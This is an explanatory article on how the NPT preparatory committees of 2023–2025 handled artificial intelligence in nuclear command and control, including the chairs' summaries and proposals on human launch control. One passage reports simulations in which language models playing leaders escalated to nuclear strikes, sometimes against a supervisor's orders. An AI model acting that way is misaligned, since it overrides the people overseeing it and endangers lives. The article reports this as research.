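# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control at the NPT preparatory committees of 2023–2025 and the 2026 Review Conference

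## How the treaty is reviewed and where AI enters nuclear command and control

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years and prepare for it at three earlier sessions. In the 2023–2026 cycle, some parties tried to agree on wording about artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order.

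Under the treaty's bargain, most parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, the five recognised nuclear-weapon States (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise to work towards disarmament, and all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty of general and complete disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the parties' agreements do not bind them.

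Until the five nuclear-weapon states disarm, no article of the treaty regulates how they run their arsenals. States therefore discuss AI as part of risk reduction, which covers measures that make nuclear use by accident, miscalculation or escalation less likely without necessarily cutting the number of weapons. Risk reduction is a sensitive subject because a government that can point to safer arsenals may feel less pressure to have smaller ones, and texts on it tend to include a reminder that it does not replace disarmament.

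### The review cycle and its documents

Three Main Committees divide the work of a Review Conference, and the first deals with Article VI. Under the draft rules of procedure for 2026, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), delegates are to make every effort to settle matters of substance by consensus, which in practice means that no party objects. A vote is formally possible, but the President must first defer it for 48 hours and keep looking for agreement. A two-thirds majority of those voting can then carry the text, provided it includes at least half plus one of the states taking part. Diplomats still treat consensus as the real rule, since the nuclear-weapon States could ignore a demand that a majority voted to place on them.

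Review conferences often fail to reach consensus. Human Rights Now's *Report on The Tenth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2022) counts five of the ten conferences held between 1975 and 2022 as having adopted a final document; those of 1980, 1990, 2005, 2015 and 2022 did not. The Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference* reports that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States blocked the text in 2015, and that Russia was the only state to oppose it openly in 2022.

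Delegates produce a great deal of paper along the way, and most of it commits nobody. From the strongest standing to the weakest:

| Document | Who stands behind it | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted outcome document | All parties at a Review Conference, by consensus | A political commitment that later conferences cite |
| Agreed recommendations | All parties at a preparatory session, by consensus | Joint advice to the Review Conference |
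| Chair's factual summary, issued as a working paper | The chair of the session | One diplomat's account of what states said |
| National or group working paper | The states that sign it | The position of those states |
| Unadopted conference room paper | Nobody, once the meeting ends | Evidence of how near the parties came |

The top row has lasting effects: the parties' 2022 draft still reaffirmed decisions from 1995, 2000 and 2010. The second row is mostly an aspiration. The 2000 Review Conference told the last preparatory session of each cycle to try for a consensus report with recommendations. But Kuramitsu (2025) points out in *States-Parties Prepare for NPT Review Conference* that no preparatory session since 2002 has adopted even a chair's factual summary by consensus. Chairs issue their summaries as working papers instead. In 2019 the chair also issued a set of recommendations this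 way, and a footnote in that NPT Preparatory Committee paper records that it went forward "under the Chair's own authority". In 2023 Iran's objection kept even a working-paper summary off the official record.

A chair's summary is still useful if one pays attention to the verbs. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's factual summary* (2017) opens with what "States parties reaffirmed", then within a few lines uses "It was mentioned that". The first phrase signals broad agreement, while the second may mean that only one delegation raised the point.

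The conference room papers in the bottom row are more useful to historians than their formal standing suggests. Any government can quickly write a working paper setting out its own views, but a conference room paper, which is a draft that negotiators circulate during the meeting, has usually been through rounds of bargaining with the states it would bind. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists several versions of each Main Committee's report, followed by a draft final document on 22 August and two revisions on 25 August.

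### Where AI could enter, step by step

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that nuclear operations have for decades used rule-based programs, which experts build by hand from if-then instructions. Machine learning, in which software derives its own patterns from data, is newer. In 2019 they judged it too immature for nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it slowly. In September 2026, however, the Nuclear Threat Initiative described AI as already supporting intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*.

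The chain begins with sensing. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, radars detect the missile in flight, and semi-automated systems turn those signals into tracks. AI could make the tracks cleaner. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, or spot unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors may be the most valuable use, since technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. But learned patterns are brittle. An adversary can feed a neural network inputs designed to make it misidentify something with high confidence, or can corrupt its training data. And no country has ever come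 under a nuclear missile attack, so the software can learn only from tests, space launches and simulations.

Someone then has to judge whether the warning indicates an attack, an exercise, a satellite launch or a fault. AI could combine radar, satellite and intelligence data faster than a team of analysts, leaving more time to think. But Agahi observes that software that is good at detecting a launch may not account for the political and military context that makes a launch threatening or harmless. The human failure that most worries specialists at this stage is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgment. Horowitz and colleagues write of users "surrendering their judgment to the system in a crisis".

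*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people at the US Military Academy were better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias than the general public. This is evidence against the gloomier accounts, and it suggests that training helps. But the experiment's conditions differ considerably from those facing an officer who has minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack has begun. The researchers caution that danger can come from senior commanders who choose to field a flawed system, as well as from individual operators. People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they disregard a machine that is right, and correcting one error does not automatically correct the other.

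AI could also help advise leaders by summarising the situation, estimating what the adversary intends and laying out options, a use that gets less public attention than it deserves. The US military's Joint All-Domain Command and Control plan would link its sensors and forces into one network, using AI mainly to interpret incoming data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. They also review simulations in which language models play national decision-makers. In a 2024 set, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not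 prevent it. The rates mean little now, because developers have since replaced all of these models several times and nobody proposes letting a chatbot launch nuclear weapons. But the results show that a fluent AI adviser can be biased towards escalation in ways its users did not ask for and might not notice.

The Soviet Union automated part of the process of authorising a nuclear launch with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once switched on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a live communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

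A state might want such a system because it fears losing the ability to retaliate, or because it wants its threats believed. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the second motive in survey experiments on British members of parliament and the British public, using a hypothetical future Russian invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, which they call inconsistent, that people take a nuclear threat more seriously when an automated system backs it. The danger of such a system is that a sensor error can trigger a transfer of launch authority.

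In the last stage, transmission, automation can help carry an order to submarines, bombers and missile crews when an attack has destroyed part of the network, and can help ensure that crews execute it as given. It can also make the network hard for its operators to understand. A fault or an intrusion could delay a valid order, including an order to stand down, or pass on a false one.

Because each step uses the output of the one before it, a person can keep the final decision and still be misled. Suppose a satellite registers sunlight glinting off high cloud above a missile field. Software matches the flashes to a known missile and shows five tracks with high confidence. A second program treats the five tracks as real and drafts a briefing that lists the leader's options by the minutes left for each. The duty officer has no evidence against the warning, because ground radar could not yet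 detect a missile even if one had been launched. The leader, who has sole authority, then decides. Nobody has delegated anything to a machine, but the leader's only information is a well-written briefing based on reflected sunlight.

### Three commitments a state could make

"Human control" can cover very different amounts of this chain. The narrowest commitment is that only humans authorise nuclear use. In a June 2025 report on military AI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged every state with nuclear weapons, not just the five in the NPT, to agree that humans and not machines would make any such decision (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). This commitment is clear and probably the easiest to accept, but it would not address the false warning described above. Arguably it would not rule out Dead Hand either, since a human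 officer in the bunker had the last word.

A broader commitment would have humans take part in every critical step, including those that inform the decision. It would formally cover the duty officer and the briefing, but much would depend on what counts as taking part. An officer who has ninety seconds to confirm what the screen shows is involved in some sense, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone can define meaningful control once leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or need AI just to keep pace.

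The most demanding commitment is for a state to restrict AI in the supporting systems, or at least to report how it uses AI there. A government might, for example, keep machine learning out of attack assessment, or require two independent kinds of sensor to agree before a warning goes up the chain of command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes fail-safe reviews, in which each nuclear-armed country has its systems examined periodically and independently for paths to accidental or unauthorised use. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. Of the three commitments, only this one would address the cause of the false warning, and it would require governments to open some of their most secret systems to scrutiny.

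Outsiders cannot easily check any of the three. Fujimoto and Benz contrast verifying AI with verifying the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument exists for nuclear command software.

### The starting point in 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the five nuclear-weapon States, had already made a version of the broader commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022, three days before the Tenth Review Conference opened in New York. In it they promise to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on using nuclear weapons.

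The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise back from the launch order towards warning and advice. But the three governments left themselves to decide which actions are critical, and they presented the sentence as "consistent with long-standing policy", which suggests that they did not expect to change anything. The paper does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence".

The sentence appears in a list of risk-reduction measures that the three said the Review Conference could endorse, but other passages in the July paper made it harder to endorse. Only seven months earlier, all five nuclear-weapon States had produced a joint working paper, *Strategic risk reduction* (2021). The July paper condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine as unprovoked and unlawful, so Russia was never going to sign it, and China did not sign it either. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT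 Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* reports that Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and many other non-nuclear-weapon States attacked a different passage, in which the three seemed to distinguish defensive nuclear threats from irresponsible ones.

The conference did not take up the sentence on human control. The disarmament passages of the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), issued on the closing day, come closest to AI in a clause on dialogue that would have committed the nuclear-weapon States to intensify regular talks, with one another and with the non-nuclear-weapon States, on doctrines, arsenals and the causes of tension, "as well as on the potential implications of emerging technologies". A separate item would have had them keep policies that give leaders more time to decide, which bears on the problem of false warnings but does not mention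 machines. Another would have called on them to report on all this at later preparatory sessions. Those reports would have given a limited basis for questions about AI, though a state could have met the request by reporting that talks had taken place.

The draft's clause on emerging technologies never came into effect because the parties did not adopt the draft. According to the NPT Review Conference's official record, the President asked at the closing plenary whether they would adopt it, and the Russian delegate replied that five paragraphs of a political character needed changing and that there was no consensus. Russia's objections concerned Ukraine rather than emerging technologies.

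## Vienna 2023 and Geneva 2024: what the chairs recorded

The next review cycle began less than a year after the 2022 conference failed. Delegates met in Vienna from 31 July to 11 August 2023, chaired by Jarmo Viinanen of Finland, and in Geneva from 22 July to 2 August 2024, chaired by Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan. Viinanen had to withdraw his summary of the debate, but Rakhmetullin published his, which mentions AI once.

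### Vienna 2023

AI was not a prominent subject in Vienna. No title in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* mentions it, though two of the papers concern nuclear risk in general. One, from Austria, Mexico, Thailand and eight other non-nuclear-weapon States, is about reducing the breadth of nuclear risks and avoiding new ones. The other is China's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (WP.30). According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024), a Chinese delegate recalled a year later that this paper and an accompanying statement had urged one State party, which he did not name, to stop deploying a global missile defence system. China thus used the heading "risk reduction" to make a demand about another country's defences.

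In *Behind the Scenes*, Potter (2023) draws on his experience as a delegate at every NPT review meeting since 1995. He found that delegates said little new about risk reduction and gave it less attention than in 2022. He comes closest to discussing AI when he jokes that ChatGPT would have sighed at the first nine days of stale arguments.

The more useful discussion for AI took place the week before, in a working group on improving the review process, which Viinanen also chaired. Many non-nuclear-weapon States wanted the five nuclear-weapon States to report on their arsenals in a standard format and then answer questions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were willing to reserve time for this. Russia wanted each nuclear-weapon State to decide for itself how much to disclose. China argued that reporting is not itself disarmament, and Egypt replied that disarmament still depends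 on it. Late on the last evening, China accepted a compromise text on condition that the others deleted a reference to one conference document. Russia, which had said earlier that it was too late to get instructions from Moscow, held out for substantial changes, and the group ended without agreeing on recommendations.

Viinanen then issued 26 recommendations on his own authority as WP.34, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). They do not mention AI, but he wanted the nuclear-weapon States to report, among other things, the measures they had taken against "unintended, unauthorized or accidental use". The reports would have been due three months before the relevant meeting, and written questions one month before. A non-nuclear-weapon State could then have asked a nuclear-weapon State whether it used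 machine learning to assess incoming attacks, and what would happen if the software was wrong. The answer might have been evasive, since the template allowed exceptions for national security, but it would have been on the record, and the parties had no such answer.

The main session then ended in a dispute over the chair's documents. On 10 August Viinanen circulated a draft factual summary (CRP.3) and a set of recommendations on topics for the Geneva session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists both. *The Power of Procedure* (Acheson, 2023) describes the arguments over the draft summary in some detail and does not include AI among them. Delegations disagreed about nuclear deterrence, the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and how firmly the text should commit the nuclear-weapon States to disarmament.

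One of these arguments is relevant to the later attempts to write about human control. In January 2022 the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon States had declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to the draft, States parties wanted the five to uphold that principle and "the norm against the use of nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom objected that their leaders' declaration had never implied such a norm. Their objection to a paraphrase of an existing declaration suggests that governments would probably read any new sentence about machines and launch decisions just as closely.

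### Who blocked the Vienna summary

By the final day it was clear that the parties would not adopt the summary, and Viinanen planned to issue it as his own working paper, as earlier chairs had done. Accounts differ on who stopped him. Reaching Critical Will's *2023 NPT Preparatory Committee ends with procedural turmoil* names Iran, Russia and Syria. *The 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee and the Working Group* (2023), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, attributes the block to one state.

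The two versions are easier to reconcile if the summary and the recommendations are treated separately. Iran announced that it would not let the committee's report list the summary in any form. According to Acheson, it mainly objected that the text singled it out and gave a one-sided account of the 2015 nuclear deal. Russia and Syria backed Iran, but Russia objected mostly to the recommendations, which its delegate called new and dangerous. Potter adds that China also questioned whether a chair could make recommendations to the next session, though it did not deny a chair's right to issue papers. Several states therefore objected to Viinanen's papers, but it was Iran's refusal that blocked the summary. Viinanen gave way because without a procedural report the committee would have had no record of the meeting.

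Iran had tried this before. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iran refused to let the chair's summary go forward even as a working paper at the first preparatory session of 2007, and relented only after hours of argument.

In 2023 the other delegations could have called a vote to overcome Iran's objection, but they chose not to. The committee had decided at the same session to fall back on the voting rules of the 2022 conference if it could not reach consensus. Potter thinks Iran would almost certainly have lost a vote, but several diplomats who were furious with Iran told him privately that they did not want to set the precedent because they might be in the minority next time. The Swiss ambassador, Benno Laggner, later told a VCDNP panel that the episode amounted to censorship, but he also warned that voting risked opening a Pandora's box. This reluctance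 to vote matters for AI because it means a single determined government can keep a text off the record even when its objection has nothing to do with most of the text.

The recommendations, unlike the summary of the debate, became an official paper. The document list of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) shows them as WP.38, under the milder title "Reflections by the Chair". Russia had argued that chairs in the previous cycle offered reflections, and Canada had replied that Viinanen was doing the same thing a little more directly. The paper in effect followed Viinanen's own proposal in WP.34 that each chair send the next session a paper naming areas of convergence and topics for focused discussion. The Geneva session therefore had a list of suggested topics but no official summary of the Vienna debate.

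### Geneva 2024

The United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024), Rakhmetullin's account of the second session (WP.44), mentions AI in paragraph 23 of 152. In that paragraph, "some States parties" support further work by the nuclear-weapon States on risk reduction, including work to limit how much emerging technology, "such as artificial intelligence and offensive cybercapabilities", could multiply nuclear risks.

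The request in paragraph 23 is addressed to the right governments, but it sets no deadline or forum for the "further work" and does not require anyone to report on it. A nuclear-weapon State could satisfy it by sending officials to a seminar on cyberattacks. The sentence also does not mention command and control, so it could just as well refer to software that helps a navy find enemy submarines. Some states mentioned AI here but did not ask for human control, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised in 2022 without mentioning AI.

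Paragraph 16 reports that some States parties wanted a "paradigm shift" in discussions of nuclear deterrence, with more attention to its risks, "including the unknown impact of new and disruptive technologies". Here, uncertainty about new technology is a reason to doubt that deterrence is safe at all. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons can accept the argument of paragraph 23, which treats AI as a hazard to manage, but they can hardly accept this one. The Chair then records one State party's view that deterrence serves peace, security and stability.

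The rest of the summary does not name AI, though some of its references to technology could be mistaken for references to it. In paragraph 125, "new and emerging nuclear technologies" means reactors. In paragraph 40, some States parties ask the nuclear-weapon States to refrain from using "new technologies to upgrade nuclear weapon systems", but the passage is about closing test sites and ending the research that replaces nuclear tests.

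Two other passages could cover AI without naming it. In paragraph 20, some States parties call for practical measures against miscalculation, misperception and accident, and a false warning produced by software would fall under any of these. Paragraph 151 revives the reporting idea from Vienna, again with an item on unintended, unauthorised or accidental use, but now attributes it to "many States parties". Such reporting would give governments an occasion to ask about AI, which paragraph 23 does not. The obstacle is that some nuclear-weapon States say, in paragraph 47, that they decide how much transparency is acceptable in the light of "strategic realities" and their own security interests.

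### How many states are "some"?

The subjects of the sentences in a chair's summary, like the verbs, are supposed to indicate how much support a view had. "States parties" with no qualifier suggests that nobody objected. "Many" suggests a large group and "some" a smaller one, while "one State party" usually marks a lone dissent that the chair felt obliged to include. If the wording is taken at face value, concern about AI had less support in Geneva than the reminder that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, which the summary attributes to "many".

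Delegates disputed these labels when they discussed a revised draft of the summary on 2 August. Austria complained that the Chair had applied them inconsistently and that, in the passage on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, points credited to "some States" had come from only one. China objected that the draft credited only one State party with asking the nuclear-weapon States to give up policies of using nuclear weapons first, although China recalled that many had done so. China's delegate added that it was very difficult to get the numbers right.

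Egypt suspected that overnight lobbying, rather than miscounting, explained the Chair's choice of qualifiers. The Chair's first draft had encouraged the states with the largest arsenals to take special responsibility for disarmament, without saying whose view this was. The revision attributed this call to "some States parties". In the section on non-proliferation, where the duties fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, the revised draft still used "States parties" without a qualifier. Egypt wanted both sections treated the same way. If Egypt was right, a qualifier can reflect which governments lobbied the Chair as much as what delegations said during the session.

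The "some" in paragraph 23 could therefore mean two delegations or forty. The absence of any recorded reply is a better clue to how delegations received the sentence on AI. Where a subject was contentious, the Chair tended to add an opposing view, as he did on deterrence, nuclear sharing and a moratorium on producing material for bombs. On several topics he added that some States parties did not consider the matter relevant to the treaty at all. He added nothing similar to the sentence on AI. Eighteen delegations spoke on 2 August, many with long lists of corrections, and the United Nations record contains no remark from any of them about AI. Nobody seems to have minded the sentence, which is mildly encouraging, although it is easy to tolerate a sentence that only reports what some other governments would like.

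### The dispute over the Geneva summary

The timetable made a quarrel likely. Rakhmetullin circulated his first draft (CRP.2) on the evening of 31 July. The UN building in Geneva was closed on 1 August, so he consulted the regional groups separately, collected written comments and circulated a revision early on 2 August. The only formal discussion began at 11.15 that morning and lasted about two hours.

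Most of the complaints concerned what had changed overnight. Brazil said that some of the revised paragraphs repeated the views of individual nuclear-weapon States word for word. Egypt described a pattern familiar from earlier meetings, in which a chair produces a draft that reflects the majority, the nuclear-weapon States press for changes, and the weaker version reaches the floor too late to negotiate. Egypt argued that because everyone expects the text to fail, nobody faces consequences for adding things that the majority opposes. The Arab Group, by contrast, asked for changes but still urged the committee to adopt the revision.

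Rakhmetullin concluded that there was no consensus and said he would submit a summary under his sole authority. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and New Zealand had asked him to go back to his first draft in that case. He apparently did not, since the United Nations text dated 5 August keeps the "some States parties" wording that Egypt had criticised and the defence of deterrence that Egypt had called totally unacceptable.

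Russia had wanted the chair to delete the paragraph on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. He kept it, along with a sentence in which "one State party", almost certainly Russia, maintains that the plant belongs to it. He also kept a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme that Iran had again demanded he remove. Unlike the Vienna summary, this one went onto the official record, with a caveat in its opening paragraph that it was neither agreed language nor a reflection of consensus. For AI this was a small practical gain, because delegates preparing for 2025 had an official document to cite.

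Germany backed a side event on AI and nuclear decisions during the Geneva session. Potter had noticed in Vienna that the most stimulating talk about nuclear dangers typically happened at side events.

The Chair's stated priorities reflected little of that interest. Alongside the long summary, Rakhmetullin issued a three-page paper, the United Nations' *Towards 2026* (2024), with twelve points that he hoped could help the parties find common ground as they worked towards recommendations for the Review Conference. It covers nuclear safeguards, a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, assurances to states without nuclear weapons, and civility in debate, but does not mention AI or risk reduction.

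## New York 2025: proposals on human control and the UN vote that followed

On 25 April 2025, three days before the last preparatory session opened in New York, fourteen non-nuclear-weapon States from the Stockholm Initiative submitted a working paper on emerging technologies. The group makes joint proposals on nuclear disarmament and risk reduction. Nine of the fourteen, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, are under American nuclear protection. Their paper, *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), numbered WP.35, was the first in the treaty's review process devoted to the subject, as Alvira notes in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (2025).

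### What the fourteen governments asked for

In the paper's one paragraph on the dangers of AI in nuclear systems, the fourteen warn that AI could contribute to a misreading of events through flawed design, biased data or algorithms, deliberate misuse, or its interaction with a conflict already under way. They do not say where in the chain from sensor to launch order this is most likely. In the paragraphs that follow, they warn more concretely that an intruder could plant false signals that persuade leaders an attack is imminent, and that an attack on satellites could cripple the early-warning and communications systems that depend on them. Either would also corrupt or cut off the data that AI in the chain relied on, though the fourteen treat the dangers separately.

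They are more enthusiastic about AI in other nuclear work. They suggest using it to search satellite and sensor data for hidden nuclear activity and to model the effects of different arms reductions. It could also detect anomalies for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards are checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Missile-warning software also looks for suspicious patterns in sensor data, but its errors are more dangerous because a leader who hears that missiles are on the way has only minutes to respond. If software mistakes a warehouse for an enrichment plant, the IAEA has time to ask questions.

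The fourteen mainly ask the nuclear-weapon States to "commit or reaffirm their commitment" to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This amounts to promising that only humans will authorise nuclear use, the narrowest commitment a state could make. Earlier in the paper, however, the fourteen hope for a joint commitment covering decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use. Those decisions would include a duty officer's judgment that a warning is real, so this commitment comes close to promising human involvement in every critical step. The fourteen do not explain the difference.

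The two precedents they cite differ in much the same way. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in both informing and executing nuclear decisions. The second precedent, a joint statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024, is narrower. It affirmed a need for humans to stay in charge of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and stressed that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement was valuable because it included China, which had not signed the 2022 paper. But the fourteen describe it generously, as a pledge that "decisions on nuclear weapons" must remain under human control. That wording is broader, since it could also cover decisions about targets or alert levels. The presidents had also affirmed only a need, which is weaker than a promise, and Biden left office two months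 later.

South Korea, one of the fourteen, asked for more when it spoke at the session. It wanted the Review Conference to call on all five nuclear-weapon States to endorse the 2022 wording, including the part about informing decisions. Alvira quotes its delegate as saying that 63 states had agreed to such a call at a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI.

WP.35 also makes requests that affect the supporting systems. The fourteen want regular reports on what states are doing to reduce the risks of emerging technologies. This partly matches the most demanding commitment, which is to restrict AI in the supporting systems or report how it is used there. However, a government could list its precautions without revealing where it uses AI. Fail-safe reviews come closer because independent examiners would look at the systems themselves, but the fourteen only "encourage" these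 reviews and do not ask governments to publish the findings.

Two requests do not match any of the three commitments. The first is for dialogue, among the five nuclear-weapon States and with the non-nuclear-weapon States, on how new technologies affect command systems and decision-making. The fourteen hope this will lead to a common framework for reducing risk, which might in turn lead to restrictions on AI. The second is for the nuclear-weapon States to promise not to attack or interfere with one another's command systems. This would not limit a state's own use of AI, but it would address one possible cause of a false warning.

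### The Chair's three texts

Others besides the fourteen also raised the subject. The African Group called for "full and meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems", Indonesia asked for "meaningful and effective" control, and Brazil warned that AI in command and control could be profoundly destabilising. A year earlier in Geneva, the Chair's summary had included one sentence on AI, which it attributed to "some States parties".

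Harold Agyeman of Ghana chaired the committee in New York. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* (2025) lists his draft recommendations to the Review Conference (CRP.4), dated 5 May, and a revision (CRP.4/Rev.1), dated 8 May. The first draft called for "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, much as the African Group had. According to Alvira, China objected on 8 May that the language was "poorly defined" and that "there is no internationally agreed definition".

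China was right that "human control" has no agreed definition. Bruun and colleagues describe how states have disagreed over the phrase during more than ten years of intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons. Some have argued that the law of war requires meaningful human control, which implies that a person must constantly analyse and decide. Others think the human role depends on the circumstances. In 2025 most of those states were moving towards a compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Still, diplomats often agree on phrases they have not defined, such as "good faith" in Article VI.

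Agyeman's revision dropped the word "meaningful" and changed what humans were supposed to control. The nuclear-weapon States would now reaffirm their commitment to "human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and their delivery systems". Under the first draft, a non-nuclear-weapon State could have argued that control over a weapon includes control over the software that assesses a warning. The revision made that argument much harder, because the new wording covers only the decision to use the weapons.

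Alvira traces other parts of the revised paragraph to delegations that wanted it to cover the benefits of new technology as well as the risks. El Salvador, for example, had asked for a better look at the "duality" of these technologies. The revision therefore encourages discussion of how emerging technologies could help disarmament and refers to the need for international law on them, but it does not name AI.

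The word "reaffirm" implies that all five nuclear-weapon States had already made the commitment, but Russia was not a party to either statement the Stockholm Initiative cited. The Initiative had allowed for this by writing "commit or reaffirm". A promise about using "delivery systems" could also extend to conventional strikes, which presumably nobody intended, because many missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

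The third text is the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Recommandations formulées par la présidence de la troisième session du Comité préparatoire* (2025), numbered WP.45 and dated 15 May, six days after the session ended. It carries the committee's name, but Agyeman explains in an introductory note that the parties had not reached consensus and that he was sending his recommendations to the Review Conference on his own initiative, without prejudice to any state's position. WP.45 therefore has the same standing as the chair's 2019 recommendations.

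In paragraph 18, Agyeman kept the revision's wording on human control almost unchanged. The French version refers to an "instrument" of international law where the revision had a "regime", which may only reflect the translation. The narrow commitment thus reached the Review Conference in an official document. The disarmament chapter omits the Stockholm Initiative's requests for fail-safe reviews and for non-interference with command systems. Agyeman asked the nuclear-weapon States to report in a standard format, with allowance for national security, but did not ask them to cover AI.

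### Why the parties agreed no recommendations

The parties were working on both the recommendations and a separate decision on strengthening the review process. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) reports that the parties came close to agreeing on the review process until disputes among some nuclear-weapon States, including China, emerged on the final day. That deadlock also ended work on the recommendations.

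The disagreement was about scrutiny of the nuclear-weapon States. The draft decision would have required them to submit national reports before the Review Conference and created a formal discussion of those reports. *The 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* (Parsa, 2025), an account by a policy researcher who attended, attributes the draft's failure to two unnamed states that objected to the language on transparency and accountability. China may have been one of them. Its delegate argued in the *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) that transparency, reporting and accountability cannot replace disarmament, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should act first.

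There is no evidence in these accounts that AI contributed to the failure. In his note to WP.45, Agyeman describes regional questions as especially contentious and does not mention human control. The last negotiations were private, so a delegation may have objected to paragraph 18 there, but the dispute over reporting is enough to explain the result. The parties stopped negotiating before anyone had to accept or reject the revised sentence on human control, so there is no basis for concluding that they had accepted it.

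As in Vienna, the failure did deprive the non-nuclear-weapon States of a chance to ask about AI on the record. France and the United Kingdom offered a voluntary substitute. Parsa describes well-attended side events at which each presented a draft report and answered questions, and the British also set up a mailbox for comments between sessions. Russia and China stayed away from such efforts, and the events were not part of the official proceedings.

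### Whether this treaty is the right place

In WP.35, the Stockholm Initiative concedes that managing emerging technologies "is not a direct implementation of article VI" but argues that doing so "can play a supportive role", citing the help new technologies have already given to work on verifying disarmament.

An advocate of faster disarmament could reply that this evidence concerns a different use of technology. Software that helps an inspector confirm the dismantling of a warhead serves Article VI, whereas a promise that a human will make the launch decision leaves every warhead in place and may help a government present its arsenal as responsibly managed. This seems right about Article VI. But the treaty's preamble also calls for every effort to avert the danger of nuclear war, and a false warning could start such a war. Human control can therefore be a proper subject for the parties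 without counting as disarmament. Paragraph 17 of Agyeman's recommendations similarly describes risk reduction as important but no substitute for disarmament.

Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Alvira quotes, raised a more practical objection in 2024. She warned that taking up AI in official multilateral talks could be unproductive or even damage the consensus on reducing nuclear risks. Alvira answers that the NPT lets states with and without nuclear weapons examine the subject together in a formal setting, and that the treaty will become less relevant to actual nuclear risks if its parties ignore AI. But she agrees with Rand that command and control is a difficult place to begin, because the nuclear-weapon States regard it as a matter of national security.

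Alvira therefore proposes that the parties start with AI in IAEA safeguards. The agency had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021, and its analysts still examine satellite images largely by hand, so they can usually cover only some sites. AI could sort the footage and flag changes at a facility, while inspectors would still interpret them. She also suggests an independent group of technical experts to study emerging technologies for all the parties. She hopes this cooperation would make it easier to hold talks on military uses, if governments later want them.

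Safeguards are political too. They apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, and Alvira acknowledges that many of these are reluctant to strengthen non-proliferation while disarmament is stalled. Iran had kept a chair's summary off the record in 2023, partly because of how the summary described the Iranian nuclear deal. It would be unlikely to treat software that searches for undeclared nuclear activity as a purely technical matter. It is also unclear how trust would carry over from one field to the other. The IAEA could show its member states how a program reviews camera footage, but a nuclear-weapon State would hardly reveal how its missile-warning software works.

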